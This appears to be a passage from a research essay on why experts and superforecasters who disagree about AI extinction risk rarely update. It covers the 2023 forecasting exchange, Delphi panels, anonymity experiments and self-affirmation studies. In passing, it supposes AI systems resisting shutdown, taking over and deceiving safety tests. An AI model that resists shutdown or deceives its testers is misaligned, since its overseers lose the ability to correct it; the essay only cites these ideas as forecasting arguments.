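With only 11 people in each group, these figures depend heavily on a few individuals. The skeptics' mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, even though their median rose. The individual changes in the concerned group add up to a drop of 55 percentage points, and one participant who went from 60% to 30% accounts for more than half of that.

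### The reasons participants gave

Rosenberg and colleagues published every participant's first and last forecast, with the reason for any change. Six participants in the concerned group lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Five skeptics raised theirs, four lowered them, and another corrected a typo. The other six participants, five of them in the concerned group, ended with the forecast they started with.

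| Group | Before | After | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 65% | 55% | An AI takeover might leave some humans alive |
| Concerned | 60% | 30% | Growing public and political concern about AI |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | People were taking the risk more seriously than expected |
| Concerned | 22.9% | 17.5% | Other human species had fared less badly than assumed after *Homo sapiens* arose |
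| Concerned | 21% | 18% | Had not allowed for regulation |
| Concerned | 4% | 2.4% | None |
| Skeptic | 3% | 2% | Took one argument for risk more seriously, then came to expect AI progress to stall |
| Skeptic | 1.5% | 1% | Consistency with their answer to another question |
| Skeptic | 0.4% | 1.1% | Danger during the period when AIs are gaining control |
| Skeptic | 0.2% | 0.1% | Had been hedging upward |
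| Skeptic | 0.1% | 0.12% | Uncertainty about how AI will develop |
| Skeptic | 0.1% | 0.2% | Reread the definition, and learned how worried some developers were |
| Skeptic | 0.1% | 0.02% | None for the cut, then a small rise because most others were higher |
| Skeptic | 0.05% | 0.07% | 77 years is a long time |
| Skeptic | 0.000001% | 0.0001% | Expected to revise upward later anyway |

Three of the six concerned participants who became less worried attributed this to how governments and the public were responding to AI. Those three account for 38 of the group's 55 points. GPT-4 had come out in March 2023, and regulators were starting to react. The participant who went from 60% to 30% mentioned a public statement by leading figures in AI, apparently the short warning about extinction that many of them signed on 30 May, the day before the project ended. People who follow AI policy closely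 might well have lowered their forecasts that spring without speaking to a skeptic.

But their explanations may give the skeptics too little credit. Several skeptics had argued that people would react to dangerous AI and bring it under control. Someone who came to accept this could honestly attribute the change to the news, without having to say that a rival had been right. One of the three wrote that they had been "thinking a bit more deeply" about regulation, which could have come from reading the newspaper or from arguing with a skeptic for two months. Rosenberg and colleagues also noticed an inconsistency. When asked in advance how much particular policies would change their forecasts, concerned participants usually answered "not much", yet increased attention from policymakers then changed several people's forecasts substantially. Perhaps these participants were poor at predicting what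 would change their minds, or perhaps policy wasn't the whole reason.

Only two concerned participants mentioned an argument or a fact about the danger itself. One compared AI's effect on humanity with the effect of *Homo sapiens* on other human species, and lowered their forecast after finding evidence that this base rate was less bleak than they had thought. The other, the clearest case of persuasion in the concerned group, went from 65% to 55% and credited forum discussions and the organizers' short forecasting exercises. This participant had moved some probability from extinction to a takeover in which people survive, for instance because an AI keeps them alive to trade with distant aliens, but hadn't become more confident that humans would stay in control.

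The skeptics gave more varied reasons, and three skeptics mentioned what other people believed. One took instrumental convergence more seriously after discussing it with someone whose risk estimate was higher than they had expected. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AIs with very different goals would all tend to gather resources and resist being shut down. Another was influenced by the worries of people who had helped develop AI, such as Geoffrey Hinton. A third doubled their forecast because most people's forecasts were higher, and added "Wisdom of the crowds." All three describe informational influence, but social pressure could have produced the same forecasts, and few people would tell the organizers that they had raised a forecast to fit in.

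The skeptic who took instrumental convergence more seriously kept thinking about the subject after the project formally ended and found themselves "steadily revising" their estimates downward, finishing at 2%. This would be consistent with part of the earlier increase having been politeness, but the skeptic may also have revised for the reason they gave, that AI research was becoming more secretive and regulation would slow it down. The institute would have needed to ask all 22 participants again some months later to find out whether this was typical.

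Some of the reasons show that people weren't firmly committed to their very small forecasts. One skeptic answered a series of questions about the separate steps to catastrophe and got a probability about a hundredth the size of the forecast they had been reporting. They said they had hedged upward partly because they disliked forecasting 0%. So a person's reported forecast can differ a hundredfold from their own calculation even when they aren't trying to please a rival or their own camp.

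The skeptic with the lowest intended forecast raised it a hundredfold. During a call, they said there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upward. They then realized that if they expected to raise the forecast later, it should already be higher, so they multiplied it by ten. Later they multiplied it by ten again, "sheepishly" and "with frankly very little in the way of logic". Their forecast was still only one in a million, so the change was far too small to affect the group's average.

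### What other people could see

The tournament gave participants some protection from the outside world. One said their team was a dozen "mostly anonymous usernames" they never felt connected to, but another wondered whether "strong team identities" had encouraged "tribal stubbornness". The two accounts are compatible, since Deutsch and Gerard's students also conformed more when they were on a team, even behind partitions. Experts can be anonymous to the public and still feel that they are on the experts' side.

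The usernames may also have protected the superforecasters better than the experts. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and members of a small community may recognize each other by a favorite argument or turn of phrase.

The 2023 project offered less privacy while it was running. Rosenberg and colleagues assigned aliases for their published report and changed all the quotations to American spelling so that readers couldn't guess who had written them. But the participants met one another on video calls. The institute recorded the calls, and a moderator attended most of them. Anyone who posted on the forum had probably already spent an hour explaining the same views to someone on the other side, whatever name appeared next to the post.

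Participants could also see at least some of one another's forecasts. One skeptic noted that a "Team Forecasts tab" had rounded their 1.5% up to 2%, and the skeptic who cited the wisdom of crowds obviously knew that most people's forecasts were higher. A concerned participant declined to speculate about how to build superintelligent AI because the forum was "a relatively public setting". They were probably worried about spreading a dangerous idea rather than about their reputation, but they clearly had an audience in mind.

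The labels may have made it harder to change sides. Participants wrote about the "risk-concerned team" and the "risk-skeptic team", and under one proposed crux, experts chosen by the concerned team would give the verdict. Some skeptics disliked their label. One put "risk-concerned" in scare quotes because they considered themselves concerned too, despite their low forecast. Another wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", accepting the group identity but objecting to what people assume about it.

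Participants were on fairly good terms, so politeness could have influenced their forecasts. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied with the other group, and one was dissatisfied. Six concerned participants were satisfied and three were not. Because the concerned group was more dissatisfied, it is harder to attribute their lower forecasts to courtesy alone, although the published figures don't link any individual's satisfaction to their change of forecast.

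The design also lacked most of the safeguards that would help distinguish real changes of belief from polite ones. The organizers saw every final forecast and the reason for it, and they paid participants for their time rather than their accuracy. All 22 people took part in the exchange, so there was no control group to show how much forecasts would have changed without it during an eventful spring. The organizers did check whether participants' conditional forecasts were consistent with their overall forecasts, and asked people to revise those that weren't. They had to discard only about 2% of the sets, which shows that the participants were careful, but careful people could also give consistent forecasts that they had changed only out of politeness.

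### Was social cost the obstacle?

The two projects produced similar results although they exposed participants in different ways. If fear of public embarrassment were the main reason experts didn't update, people using anonymous usernames should have changed their views more. But the tournament differed from the later project in many other ways, including its 59 questions and slow comment threads, so the comparison is only weak evidence against that explanation.

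The two groups in the 2023 project probably had different amounts to lose by changing their minds. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project, one reader argued that if people who work on AI safety are right, they are among the most important people in history, which gives them a strong motive to go on believing it. A superforecaster gives up much less by moving from 0.1% to 2 or 3%. If this is correct and social cost was the main obstacle, the skeptics should have moved more readily than the concerned group. Instead, the medians moved by the same proportion, and six concerned participants moved toward the other side, compared with five skeptics. However, the commenter may have underestimated what the skeptics had to lose. A superforecaster's reputation rests partly on not being carried away by dramatic stories, and a jump to 3% might suggest that they had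 been.

People might also have changed their beliefs and hidden it. In the simple model of a reported forecast, someone who has become less worried reports at least part of the change, however attached they are to their old number. Suppose a concerned participant's belief falls from 30% to 15%, and consistency matters four times as much to them as honesty (λ = 4, with no wish to please anyone). They report (15 + 4 × 30) / 5 = 27%. Five concerned participants reported no change, so probably few of them were hiding a change this large. But rounding could easily hide a smaller one. If the same person's belief had fallen only to 25%, they would report 29% under the model, which most people would round to 30%.

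This argument fails if people find it embarrassing to change their forecast by any amount. The model assumes that small revisions cause very little embarrassment, but a person who has publicly said "30%" for years may feel that going to 27% invites the same questions as going to 15%. They would then stay at 30% until their belief had moved far enough to justify the embarrassment. The six participants who didn't change their numbers could include people like this, but there is no way to identify them from the published data.

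A survey that one participant suggested is better evidence that the disagreement was sincere. It covered a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a severe fall in well-being. The median skeptic thought there was a 30% chance of at least one of these, and the median concerned participant 40%. For the period before 2100, the medians were 7.6% for the skeptics and 35% for the concerned group. Both groups expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future, but the skeptics' median date was 2450 and the concerned group's was 2045.

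The survey suggests that the skeptics really do expect dangerous AI to arrive much later, since they would have been unlikely to give a 30% chance of disaster by the year 3023 if they cared mostly about sounding skeptical. But nobody had built a reputation on a forecast for that year, so they risked little by agreeing about it. People often find it easiest to make concessions on questions their own side doesn't care about.

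Rosenberg and colleagues mostly explain the lack of convergence without reference to social cost. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so they reject poor engagement or misunderstanding as the cause. They found that disagreements about what will happen by 2030 explain only a small part of the gap. They think the participants started with very different assumptions and that discussion gave them little new evidence about what AI will do. Neither group trusted the other's reasoning enough to give its opinion much weight.

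This explanation fits the stated reasons fairly well, since several of the larger changes followed real events in the spring of 2023. But it doesn't rule out social cost. People may distrust a group's reasoning partly because accepting it would be awkward. Rosenberg and colleagues list "social incentives", professional training and personality among the possible causes of the deeper differences between the groups, and leave how much each matters to future research. For the tournament, Karger and colleagues instead suspected the lack of feedback on accuracy.

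### Scientists who worked with their opponents

Arguments about AI may be unusual because the participants can't run an experiment to settle them. Scientists in other fields have taken part in adversarial collaborations that produced new data, and *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports what they thought of the experience afterward. The researchers contacted 87 people from 18 projects and heard from 29, who represented 13 projects on subjects such as memory, prejudice and consciousness. Only about a third of the 29 reported updating, and the rest said either that nobody had or that it was complicated.

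By the scientists' own account, new evidence didn't reliably change their minds either. Some had good reason not to change their minds, because their results were inconclusive. One scholar reported a definite change after discovering that a decision in their own analysis had partly caused the conflict with a rival model. Others said that the new studies had shown when each side's theory held, which let everyone learn something without anyone having to concede. A scholar who had been a neutral arbiter on several projects said they had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but that the results so far hadn't warranted it.

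The scientists' accounts of whose opinions had changed are harder to trust. When they thought opinions had changed, they said either that both sides had shifted about equally or that their opponent had moved closer to them. Five complained that their opponent hadn't changed enough, and nobody said the results had favored the other side. These answers can't accurately describe 13 disputes unless the people whose theories did badly declined to answer, which is possible, since most of those contacted didn't reply. Otherwise, some of the scientists must have remembered the outcome too favorably to themselves, even though the researchers had promised them confidentiality.

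The 2023 project on AI has an advantage here because it recorded forecasts at the beginning and at the end. Fifteen of its 22 participants deliberately changed their forecasts, a much higher share than the third or so of scientists who reported updating. But four of the fifteen moved away from the other camp, and several changes were tiny. Many participants would probably not have given a clear yes or no if asked a year later whether they had changed their minds.

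Most of the scientists reported little or no conflict, and 27 of the 29 would consider doing another adversarial collaboration, so open hostility doesn't explain their reluctance to concede. Status still mattered to some. One was anxious at the start because the colleague who had proposed the project was "roughly 10 times more accomplished" than they were. All 29 had completed or nearly completed a project, so the survey missed anyone who had walked out, and those people may have found it hardest to work with an opponent.

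*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* recommends including junior researchers, who are usually less committed to a theory. It also suggests that a less prominent collaborator could stand in when a theory's main advocate won't take part. An exchange on AI risk could likewise invite a colleague of a famous forecaster. The colleague would have less reputation to lose by changing their mind, but fewer people would notice if they did.

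## Experiments that hide who is speaking

Organizers who remove everyone's name hope that a famous forecaster will be as free to change sides as a little-known colleague. Researchers have tried this with expert panels, political opponents and chatbots. Most participants were students or members of the public, so the results apply only indirectly to AI experts.

### What to hide, and from whom

Organizers can hide who wrote a rationale from the other participants, from the public or from themselves. The aliases in the 2023 study on AI risk hid participants' identities only from the public.

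Hiding identities from the researchers is harder. Participants could each choose a code word and enter it with their first and last forecasts, so that the researchers could match the two without learning whose they were. This would weaken participants' wish to please the researchers, but the researchers would struggle to confirm that a forecast came from an expert or to follow up with anyone who stopped answering.

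Organizers can also hide a person's name while showing their camp, for instance by labeling a rationale "skeptic". Hiding the camp is harder on AI risk because the forecast tends to reveal it. A reader who sees "25%" next to an unsigned rationale can probably guess the writer's camp. To conceal it, organizers would have to circulate the reasons without the numbers, and even then most of the reasons would favor one side, which would hint at the camp.

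A lasting pseudonym protects people less than it seems to. Someone who posts as "Heron" for two months builds a reputation under that name and may be embarrassed to contradict what they wrote in the first week.

The effect of anonymity is easy to miss because it can change individual forecasts without changing their average. In the model of a reported forecast, Ruth and Tom both reported 20%, Ruth because she was embarrassed to move and Tom because he was being polite. In complete privacy, she would have reported 15% and he would have reported 25%, which also average 20%. A study that compared only the average movement of named and anonymous groups would show no effect, even though anonymity had let both of them report what they believed.

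### A Delphi round, step by step

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, among them Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get better forecasts from experts than a meeting would produce. According to Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, the main aim was to avoid dominant individuals and pressure to conform to the majority. Both can make people agree too easily, but the method also addresses reluctance to change one's mind. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, explain that repeating the questionnaire lets panelists change their judgments "without fear of losing face in the eyes of the (anonymous) others".

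In the classical version of the method, twelve experts forecasting the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 would each start by listing, alone, the issues they think matter. A facilitator merges the lists into a questionnaire and sends it back, and each expert privately gives a probability. The facilitator then tells everyone the median and the quartiles, which enclose the middle half of the answers. If the median is 4% and the quartiles are 1% and 15%, anyone below 1% or above 15% may have to explain anonymously why they disagree with most of the panel. All twelve read these explanations and answer again. The facilitator repeats this until the answers settle, then takes the median or mean of the last round as the group's forecast.

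Rowe and Wright suggest collecting anonymous reasons from every panelist, since people can make the same forecast for quite different reasons. They recommend five to 20 panelists and think three rounds are generally enough. They also warn against adding rounds to force a consensus when panelists disagree for fundamental reasons, as they do about AI risk.

### Who moves, and whether they improve

Delphi panels have a good record on accuracy. By Rowe and Wright's count, they beat ordinary meetings in five studies, lost in one and tied in one. Against the simple average of answers from people who never interact, they won twelve times, lost twice and tied twice. But in two studies, researchers ran control groups whose members answered the questions again without hearing from anyone. Panel feedback either gave no improvement beyond that of answering again or made the answers worse. Some of Delphi's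 advantage may therefore come from giving people a second chance to think.

The feedback in those two studies was poor, though, and an experiment by Rowe and Wright (1996) suggests that the content of feedback matters a great deal. Between rounds, some of their panelists saw the group's average, some saw other people's reasons without the average, and some saw no feedback. Those who read reasons changed their forecasts less than the others, but their accuracy improved most because their changes tended to be in the right direction. In this experiment, then, how far people moved their forecasts was a poor measure of how useful the feedback was.

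Rowe and Wright interpret this as evidence that normative influence changes people's answers more, while informational influence leads them to better answers. But the panelists who saw no feedback also made larger changes than those who read reasons, and they had no group average to conform to. Perhaps people who answer the same question twice change their answers for no particular reason, and reading someone's argument gives them a reason to keep their first answer unless the argument is good.

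Anonymous panelists still face pressure to agree with the majority. Their answers generally converge over the rounds, and Bolger and Wright conclude from the social psychology literature that both normative and informational pressures toward consensus remain. They also warn that a panelist's confidence may signal status even when it isn't a valid guide to expertise. An unsigned rationale can still seem to come from someone important. Panelists can also see from the median where the majority stands, even though no one is named.

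The make-up of the panel matters as much as the secrecy. If the organizers recruit nine concerned researchers and three skeptics, the median estimate will fall among the concerned researchers' estimates, and the skeptics will feel most of the pull toward it. With an equal split, the mean can be a figure that nobody believes. If ten people say 0.1% and ten say 25%, the mean is about 12.5%.

People can also change their minds more often without improving their judgments more. In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) varied the size of the group whose opinions people received before revising a forecast. The chance that people changed their minds followed a U-shaped pattern as group size increased, but group size had no effect on how much they changed for the better.

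A related method, the nominal group technique, offers a rough test of whether hiding names during the discussion helps. Participants talk to one another openly but make their final judgments alone. Rowe and Wright found two studies in which this technique outperformed Delphi, three with no notable difference and one in which Delphi did better. These results show no clear gain in accuracy from keeping people anonymous while they argue, provided that they give their final answers alone. Organizers of a study of AI risk could therefore keep the video calls and collect each participant's last forecast privately.

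These experiments often asked students questions such as the diameter of Jupiter. Someone with no idea of the answer has little reason to resist the group. Rowe and Wright expect experts to keep their estimates unless they can see why the feedback deserves weight. They cite an experiment in which computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions from their own field and less accurate on others. This is encouraging for panels of experts, but the researchers could look up the answers to these questions, and it isn't obvious whose field a question about AI in 2100 belongs to.

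### Party logos and Arctic ice

People who argue for hiding which camp a speaker belongs to most often cite an experiment on Arctic sea ice. In *Social learning and partisan bias in the interpretation of climate trends*, Guilbeault, Becker and Centola (2018) recruited 2,400 Americans online, half liberal and half conservative. Participants looked at a graph of NASA data from 1979 to 2013 and forecast the amount of ice in 2025. The long-term trend is downward, but the amount varies from year to year, and some people see a recovery in the last few points. Each person answered three times, with one minute per answer, and could earn up to $2.50 for accuracy.

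Some participants worked alone. The rest belonged to networks of 20 liberals and 20 conservatives, and before each revision they saw the average answer of four other members. In one version they saw only this average. In another, the logos of the Democratic and Republican parties appeared under the average. In a third, participants saw the four members' usernames and whether each was liberal or conservative.

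At the start, 61% of conservatives and 74% of liberals correctly predicted a decline, according to Scientific American's *Harnessing the Power of "Collective Intelligence" to Change Beliefs about Global Warming*. People who worked alone barely improved. In the networks without political cues, the figures rose to 88% for conservatives and 86% for liberals, as Sloane reports in *Can Social Media Networks Reduce Political Polarization on Climate Change?* The gap disappeared in those networks but remained in the ones with logos or labels. Damon Centola told Sloane that the improvements "vanished completely with the mere suggestion of political party."

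The detailed results are less dramatic. The supplement to *Social Learning and Partisan Bias in the Interpretation of Climate Trends* also reports how far people's estimates were from NASA's projection of about 4 million square kilometers. The table shows how much this error fell on average between the first answer and the last, in millions of square kilometers.

| What participants saw | Conservatives | Liberals |
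|---|---|---|
| Nothing from others | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Others' average answer | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Average answer and party logos | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Average answer, usernames and ideology | 0.57 | 0.58 |

On this measure, conservatives improved by about the same amount whether or not they saw political cues. Liberals improved more with the cues, although one network that did badly lowered their average in the version without them. For conservatives, only the networks without cues differed significantly from people working alone (P = 0.05, against 0.12 for each of the other two), but a difference between two P values isn't evidence that the logos did harm. The claim that logos block learning therefore depends on how many people got the direction of the trend right.

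The researchers also ran the versions at different times. In each period they randomly assigned people to work alone or to join one kind of network, so assignment between networks with and without logos wasn't random. A smaller follow-up avoided this problem. It showed 677 people four answers written by the researchers, two wrong and two right, and told a random half that the wrong answers came from conservatives and the right ones from liberals. Conservatives who didn't see these labels corrected themselves at a statistically significant rate, while those who saw them didn't. Liberals improved either way. This supports the original finding, though the supplement reports separate tests for the two groups of conservatives and no direct comparison between them.

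If the logos did matter, embarrassment in front of others can't be the reason, since nobody in that version could see anyone's name or politics. More likely, the logos reminded people which side they were on or made them suspect that the average came from opponents. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023), in *Reasoning about climate change*, point out that studies of partisan bias often fail to separate party loyalty from what people already believe. A conservative who expects liberals to exaggerate climate change has some reason to discount their answers, regardless of party loyalty.

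This suggests that organizers of an exchange on AI risk should drop team labels as well as names. Participants in the 2023 study had team labels and would have remembered their own even in an anonymous forum. But the groups still need members from both sides. In networks made up only of conservatives, without any political cues, 71% ended up predicting a decline, compared with 88% in the mixed networks.

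Most participants had the direction right from the start, so moving toward the group also meant moving toward the truth. The study used one question and did not show a lasting effect on people's beliefs about the climate. Nobody can say in advance whether an AI skeptic who moves toward the average is correcting an error or picking one up.

### Anonymous conversations with an opponent

People who argue about AI risk exchange reasons as well as numbers, so experiments with real conversations resemble these arguments more closely. Combs, Tierney and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing political polarization in the United States with a mobile chat platform*, built an app that paired Republicans with Democrats to discuss immigration or gun control. They gave everyone a gender-neutral pseudonym and asked for 14 thoughtful replies over a week. A control group wrote an essay on the same subject.

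Several days later, all 1,419 participants filled in what looked like an unrelated survey about health. It repeated the political questions from a survey they had taken before the chats. This helped guard against politeness and demand effects, because the chat partner was gone and participants had little reason to connect the survey with the app. People who had chatted were 0.22 standard deviations less polarized than the essay writers (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.41). The polarization measure combined their opinions on the issue with their feelings about the two parties.

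Combs and colleagues also varied what the app told people about their partner's party. People who correctly learned that their partner belonged to the other party became less polarized by 0.25 standard deviations, and people who were falsely told that their partner shared their party became less polarized by 0.26. When the app didn't mention party, the effect was only 0.15 and not statistically significant. The groups were too small for a precise comparison, but there is no sign that hiding the partner's party helped.

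This result and the ice experiment's seem to conflict because the two measured different things. People judge a graph more easily when they aren't thinking about politics. But to discover that their opponents are more reasonable than they thought, they have to know they are talking to an opponent. Combs and colleagues suggest that labels helped people connect the conversation with their stereotypes. The app without labels had almost no effect on feelings about the parties (0.05) but a larger one on the issue itself (0.15). Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) support this explanation in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, which attributes the reduction in polarization to AI conversation partners that defied what people expected of a partisan.

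An exchange on AI risk could use both findings by hiding which camp each participant belongs to until everyone has given their final forecasts. A concerned researcher might then learn that a rationale they had admired came from a skeptic, which might affect how carefully they read skeptics in future.

The chat experiment can't show that anonymity caused the change, because nobody used their real name. A reanalysis also weakens its evidence a little. According to *Reducing political polarization in the United States with a mobile chat platform*, an entry in FORRT's replication catalog, Lacko and Prošek (2025) reproduced the calculations, but a Bayesian analysis favored an effect over no effect for only two of the results. The British experiment *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters, but less so when they disagreed* is another reason for caution, since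 organizers of exchanges on AI risk choose people because they disagree. Warmer feelings also don't have to change anyone's forecast, as the mostly satisfied skeptics in the 2023 study showed.

### Conceding to a machine

A conversation with a language model is about as anonymous as a debate can be. The model doesn't belong to either side and won't mention a concession to the person's colleagues later. If the main obstacle to changing one's mind is having to admit defeat to another person, people should change their minds much more easily when talking to a model.

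In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with a language model, which argued against it with facts chosen to fit their reasons. Belief fell substantially, and the drop lasted when the researchers checked again later. A drop caused by politeness should have faded by then, so the result looks more like internalization than compliance. The study doesn't show whether it mattered that people were talking to a machine, because a person with the same facts might have done just as well.

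In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters who people think they are talking to. They noted that people may be reluctant to admit doubt to another human and that talking privately to a language model "lowers that social cost". All 955 participants in the final sample talked to GPT-4o. Some believed in a conspiracy theory, and others held a different belief that most experts would reject. The researchers told a random half that they were talking to an AI and the other half that it was an "expert". They also gave some participants a version of the model that wrote more like a person.

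None of this made a significant difference. On a scale from 0 to 100, confidence fell by an average of 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs, whoever people thought they were talking to. Many people in the "expert" group believed the label. When later describing their partner, 45% used words that clearly meant a human, while 21% suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI didn't change the result. More people dropped out of the "expert" group (47.5%, against 42.7%), but the result held even when the researchers assumed that nobody who left had changed their mind.

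This is the most direct evidence so far that the social cost of conceding to a human can be small. But the word "expert" may have had two effects that canceled out. Participants learned from it that a person was present, which could make conceding harder, and that the person knew the subject, which is a good reason to listen. Boissin and colleagues mention a working paper in which AI-written corrections were more persuasive when people thought they came from a human expert. Describing the partner as "another participant" would have been a cleaner test of embarrassment.

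The participants had little to lose in any case. They were anonymous members of an online panel, the expert was a stranger, and nobody they knew would find out if they changed their minds. An AI researcher who concedes to a well-known critic has more to lose.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports that people who took their opponent for an AI tended to agree with it more. Its debates were more like contests, with each person defending an assigned side for about ten minutes. In most versions of the experiment, debating made people more attached to the side they had defended, even though the researchers had chosen it for them. GPT-4 reversed this only when it had personal information about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation. It kept most of that advantage after the researchers accounted for whether people thought they were facing a machine. So the belief that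 no human was watching can't explain most of GPT-4's success, and the random assignment in Boissin and colleagues' study gives little reason to think it explains much of the rest.

Chatbots can also move political opinions. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports that they reduced polarization in two preregistered trials with representative American samples. On AI risk, though, a chatbot isn't a neutral partner. A researcher who fears that AI systems will deceive people might dislike being told by one that there is little to worry about, and might reasonably wonder how its developer had trained it. The chatbot also lacks a large body of settled facts to draw on. It can correct a false claim about a historical event, but about the year 2100 it has only the same disputed arguments as everyone else.

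A better experiment would give AI experts the same rationale but tell some that a prominent critic wrote it, some that an unnamed colleague did and some that a language model did. If experts changed their views least when they thought the critic had written it, rivalry might be the reason, but so might distrust of that critic's judgment.

### What anonymity costs

Hiding a name also hides information that a reader could sensibly use. An unsigned rationale claiming that the current tests for deceptive behavior fail on the newest AI systems might come from someone who ran the tests or from someone who read about them. Suppose the first person would make this claim 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false, and the second would make it 60% of the time if it were true and 40% if it were false. A reader who initially gave the claim a 10% chance of being true should raise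 that to 50% after hearing it from the first person, but only to about 14% after hearing it from the second. Without a name, the reader has to guess which of them wrote it, and may ignore first-hand knowledge.

Organizers can restore some of the information lost by hiding the speaker if they attach a short description, such as "has tested AI systems for deception". The description has to be vague, since a precise one may fit only a handful of people and so reveal who is speaking. If participants forecast both before and after they see it, the difference would show how much weight they put on the source. The loss may also be smaller than it appears. Rowe and Wright cite evidence that expertise helps people judge the present more than it helps them predict change.

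Anonymity can also make people careless. Bolger and colleagues note that people may do less when they share responsibility with a group, especially if the group is large and its members are far apart, which describes an online forum quite well. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock raise the broader objection that people tend to think more self-critically when they expect to justify their reasoning to an audience whose views they don't know. When they know the audience's views, they often just say what it wants to hear.

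An organizer may be able to keep participants anonymous and still hold them accountable. Participants could explain their forecasts to a reader whose views on AI risk they don't know, and who will judge the quality of their reasoning without seeing their names. A researcher worried about AI risk then can't tell whether a higher or lower forecast would please the reader. This keeps the pressure to think carefully and removes most of the pressure to agree, although the researcher might guess that the reader is also worried, as many in the field are.

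People may also misjudge how much a more open exchange would hurt them. In *The Zoom solution*, Binnquist, Dolbier and colleagues (2022) arranged video calls between 122 people with opposing politics, some in private and some in front of a silent audience from their own side. Participants' predictions of how the conversation would go were largely inaccurate. Experts who have never conceded anything in public might likewise be avoiding only mild embarrassment, though those who have seen newspapers report a colleague's revised forecast have better evidence of what to expect.

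The most practical objection to anonymity is that it may fail, because specialists in AI risk know one another's writing. People who debated GPT-4 recognized it as an AI about three-quarters of the time after a few short messages, apparently from its style, though they did no better than chance when their opponent was human. Recognizing a particular colleague is a different task, but specialists have far more writing to go on. Hiding which camp a speaker belongs to may fail too. In *A political spectrograph*, published in May 2026, people placed political statements at much the same point between left and right whether or not they were told the speaker's party, presumably because the words had already made the party fairly clear.

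An editor or a language model could rewrite every rationale in the same plain style. This would remove an author's favorite phrases, but readers could still recognize the author's favorite arguments. A careless rewrite might also lose the detail that made an argument convincing, so authors would need to approve the new version. Organizers could also recruit less prominent people, whose opinions are harder to recognize.

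Participants don't need perfect secrecy, as long as enough others could plausibly have written the same thing. But they have to believe they are hidden in this way, or they will write as if they had signed their names. Organizers can easily check both points. At the end, they could ask participants how likely they thought it was that others had recognized them, and then have everyone guess who wrote each rationale. On a panel of twelve, a blind guess among the other eleven would be right about 9% of the time.

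## Experiments on self-affirmation

Anonymity doesn't protect a participant's self-image. An AI researcher may find it painful to conclude, even in private, that they have misjudged their field's main danger for ten years. Self-affirmation, a short writing exercise about something a person values, is meant to ease that pain. Early experiments on small groups of students were encouraging, but larger ones have mostly found little or no effect.

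### Why writing about friendship might change a forecast

In 1988, the social psychologist Claude Steele proposed self-affirmation theory, which holds that people want to see themselves as good and capable overall, and that this self-image has many sources, such as work, friendships and a sense of humor. When evidence threatens one source, people get defensive and often find fault with the evidence. But they can also restore their self-image by thinking about another source. For example, a safety researcher who has just remembered being a good friend has less need to prove the skeptics wrong. *Effects of experimentally induced self-affirmation on the openness to meat reduction* adds that defending oneself takes up attention, so affirmed people should also have more attention left for the argument.

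Two older ideas predict otherwise. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, people dislike holding beliefs that contradict each other, and remembering a friendship doesn't remove the contradiction. Earlier studies had also found that people with high self-esteem were harder to persuade, so thinking well of themselves might make people more stubborn. Cohen, Aronson and Steele (2000), in *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence*, reported three experiments that set these predictions against one another. The usual procedure, with small variations, is as follows:

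1. Participants rank a list of about eleven values and traits, such as creativity, athletics and relations with friends. The researchers leave out anything connected with the issue.
2. A random half write about their top value and a time when it mattered to them. The others write about why a value they ranked ninth might matter to someone else, or list everything they ate and drank in the past two days.
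3. Everyone reads evidence against their own view.
4. Everyone rates the evidence and gives their opinion again.

Cohen and colleagues chose a list of meals as the comparison because students tend to turn almost any writing about themselves into an affirmation.

### Death penalty reports and an abortion debate

In the first experiment, 72 students who strongly favored or opposed the death penalty thought they were in a memory study. After the writing exercise, each read a four-page scientific report, invented by the researchers, that attacked their position. Supporters read that murder rates had risen in 12 of 14 states that adopted the death penalty, and opponents read that they had fallen.

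Students who had written about their top value responded more favorably to the report and its authors than students who had listed their meals (p = 0.01). But both groups changed their opinion of the death penalty by about as much, 1.74 points on a 13-point scale for the first group and 1.56 for the second. Self-affirmation might likewise lead an AI expert to respect a skeptic's rationale more but report the same forecast.

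Cohen and colleagues also tried a stronger affirmation. They gave 80 students a test of "social perceptiveness" and told about half of them that they had scored in the top 5%. This time the praised students changed their opinions more than the others did, by 1.93 points on a 7-point scale compared with 1.25, or just under half a standard deviation. Of the 42 praised students, 26 (62%) moved by at least two points, compared with 15 of the 38 others (39.5%). If one fewer praised student had moved that far, this second comparison would have missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

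Praise from an experimenter also differs from writing about friendship. Cohen and colleagues didn't measure mood in this experiment, so the praised students' answers may reflect only a good mood or warmth toward the person who praised them. But the students sealed their anonymous answers in an envelope, which makes politeness a less likely explanation.

In the third experiment, 64 students read a debate about abortion and did the writing exercise afterwards. Students tended to rate the debater on their own side more highly, but the gap was smaller among those who were affirmed (1.00 points on a nine-point scale, against 1.74). The debate also gave affirmed students a smaller boost in confidence in their own views. The gap was smaller mostly because they were more critical of their own side's debater; they didn't rate the opposing debater significantly higher. This could be useful in an argument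 about AI risk, because a concerned researcher who notices that some familiar arguments for concern are weak can lower their forecast without accepting anything a skeptic has said.

### Loyalty, rationality and compromise

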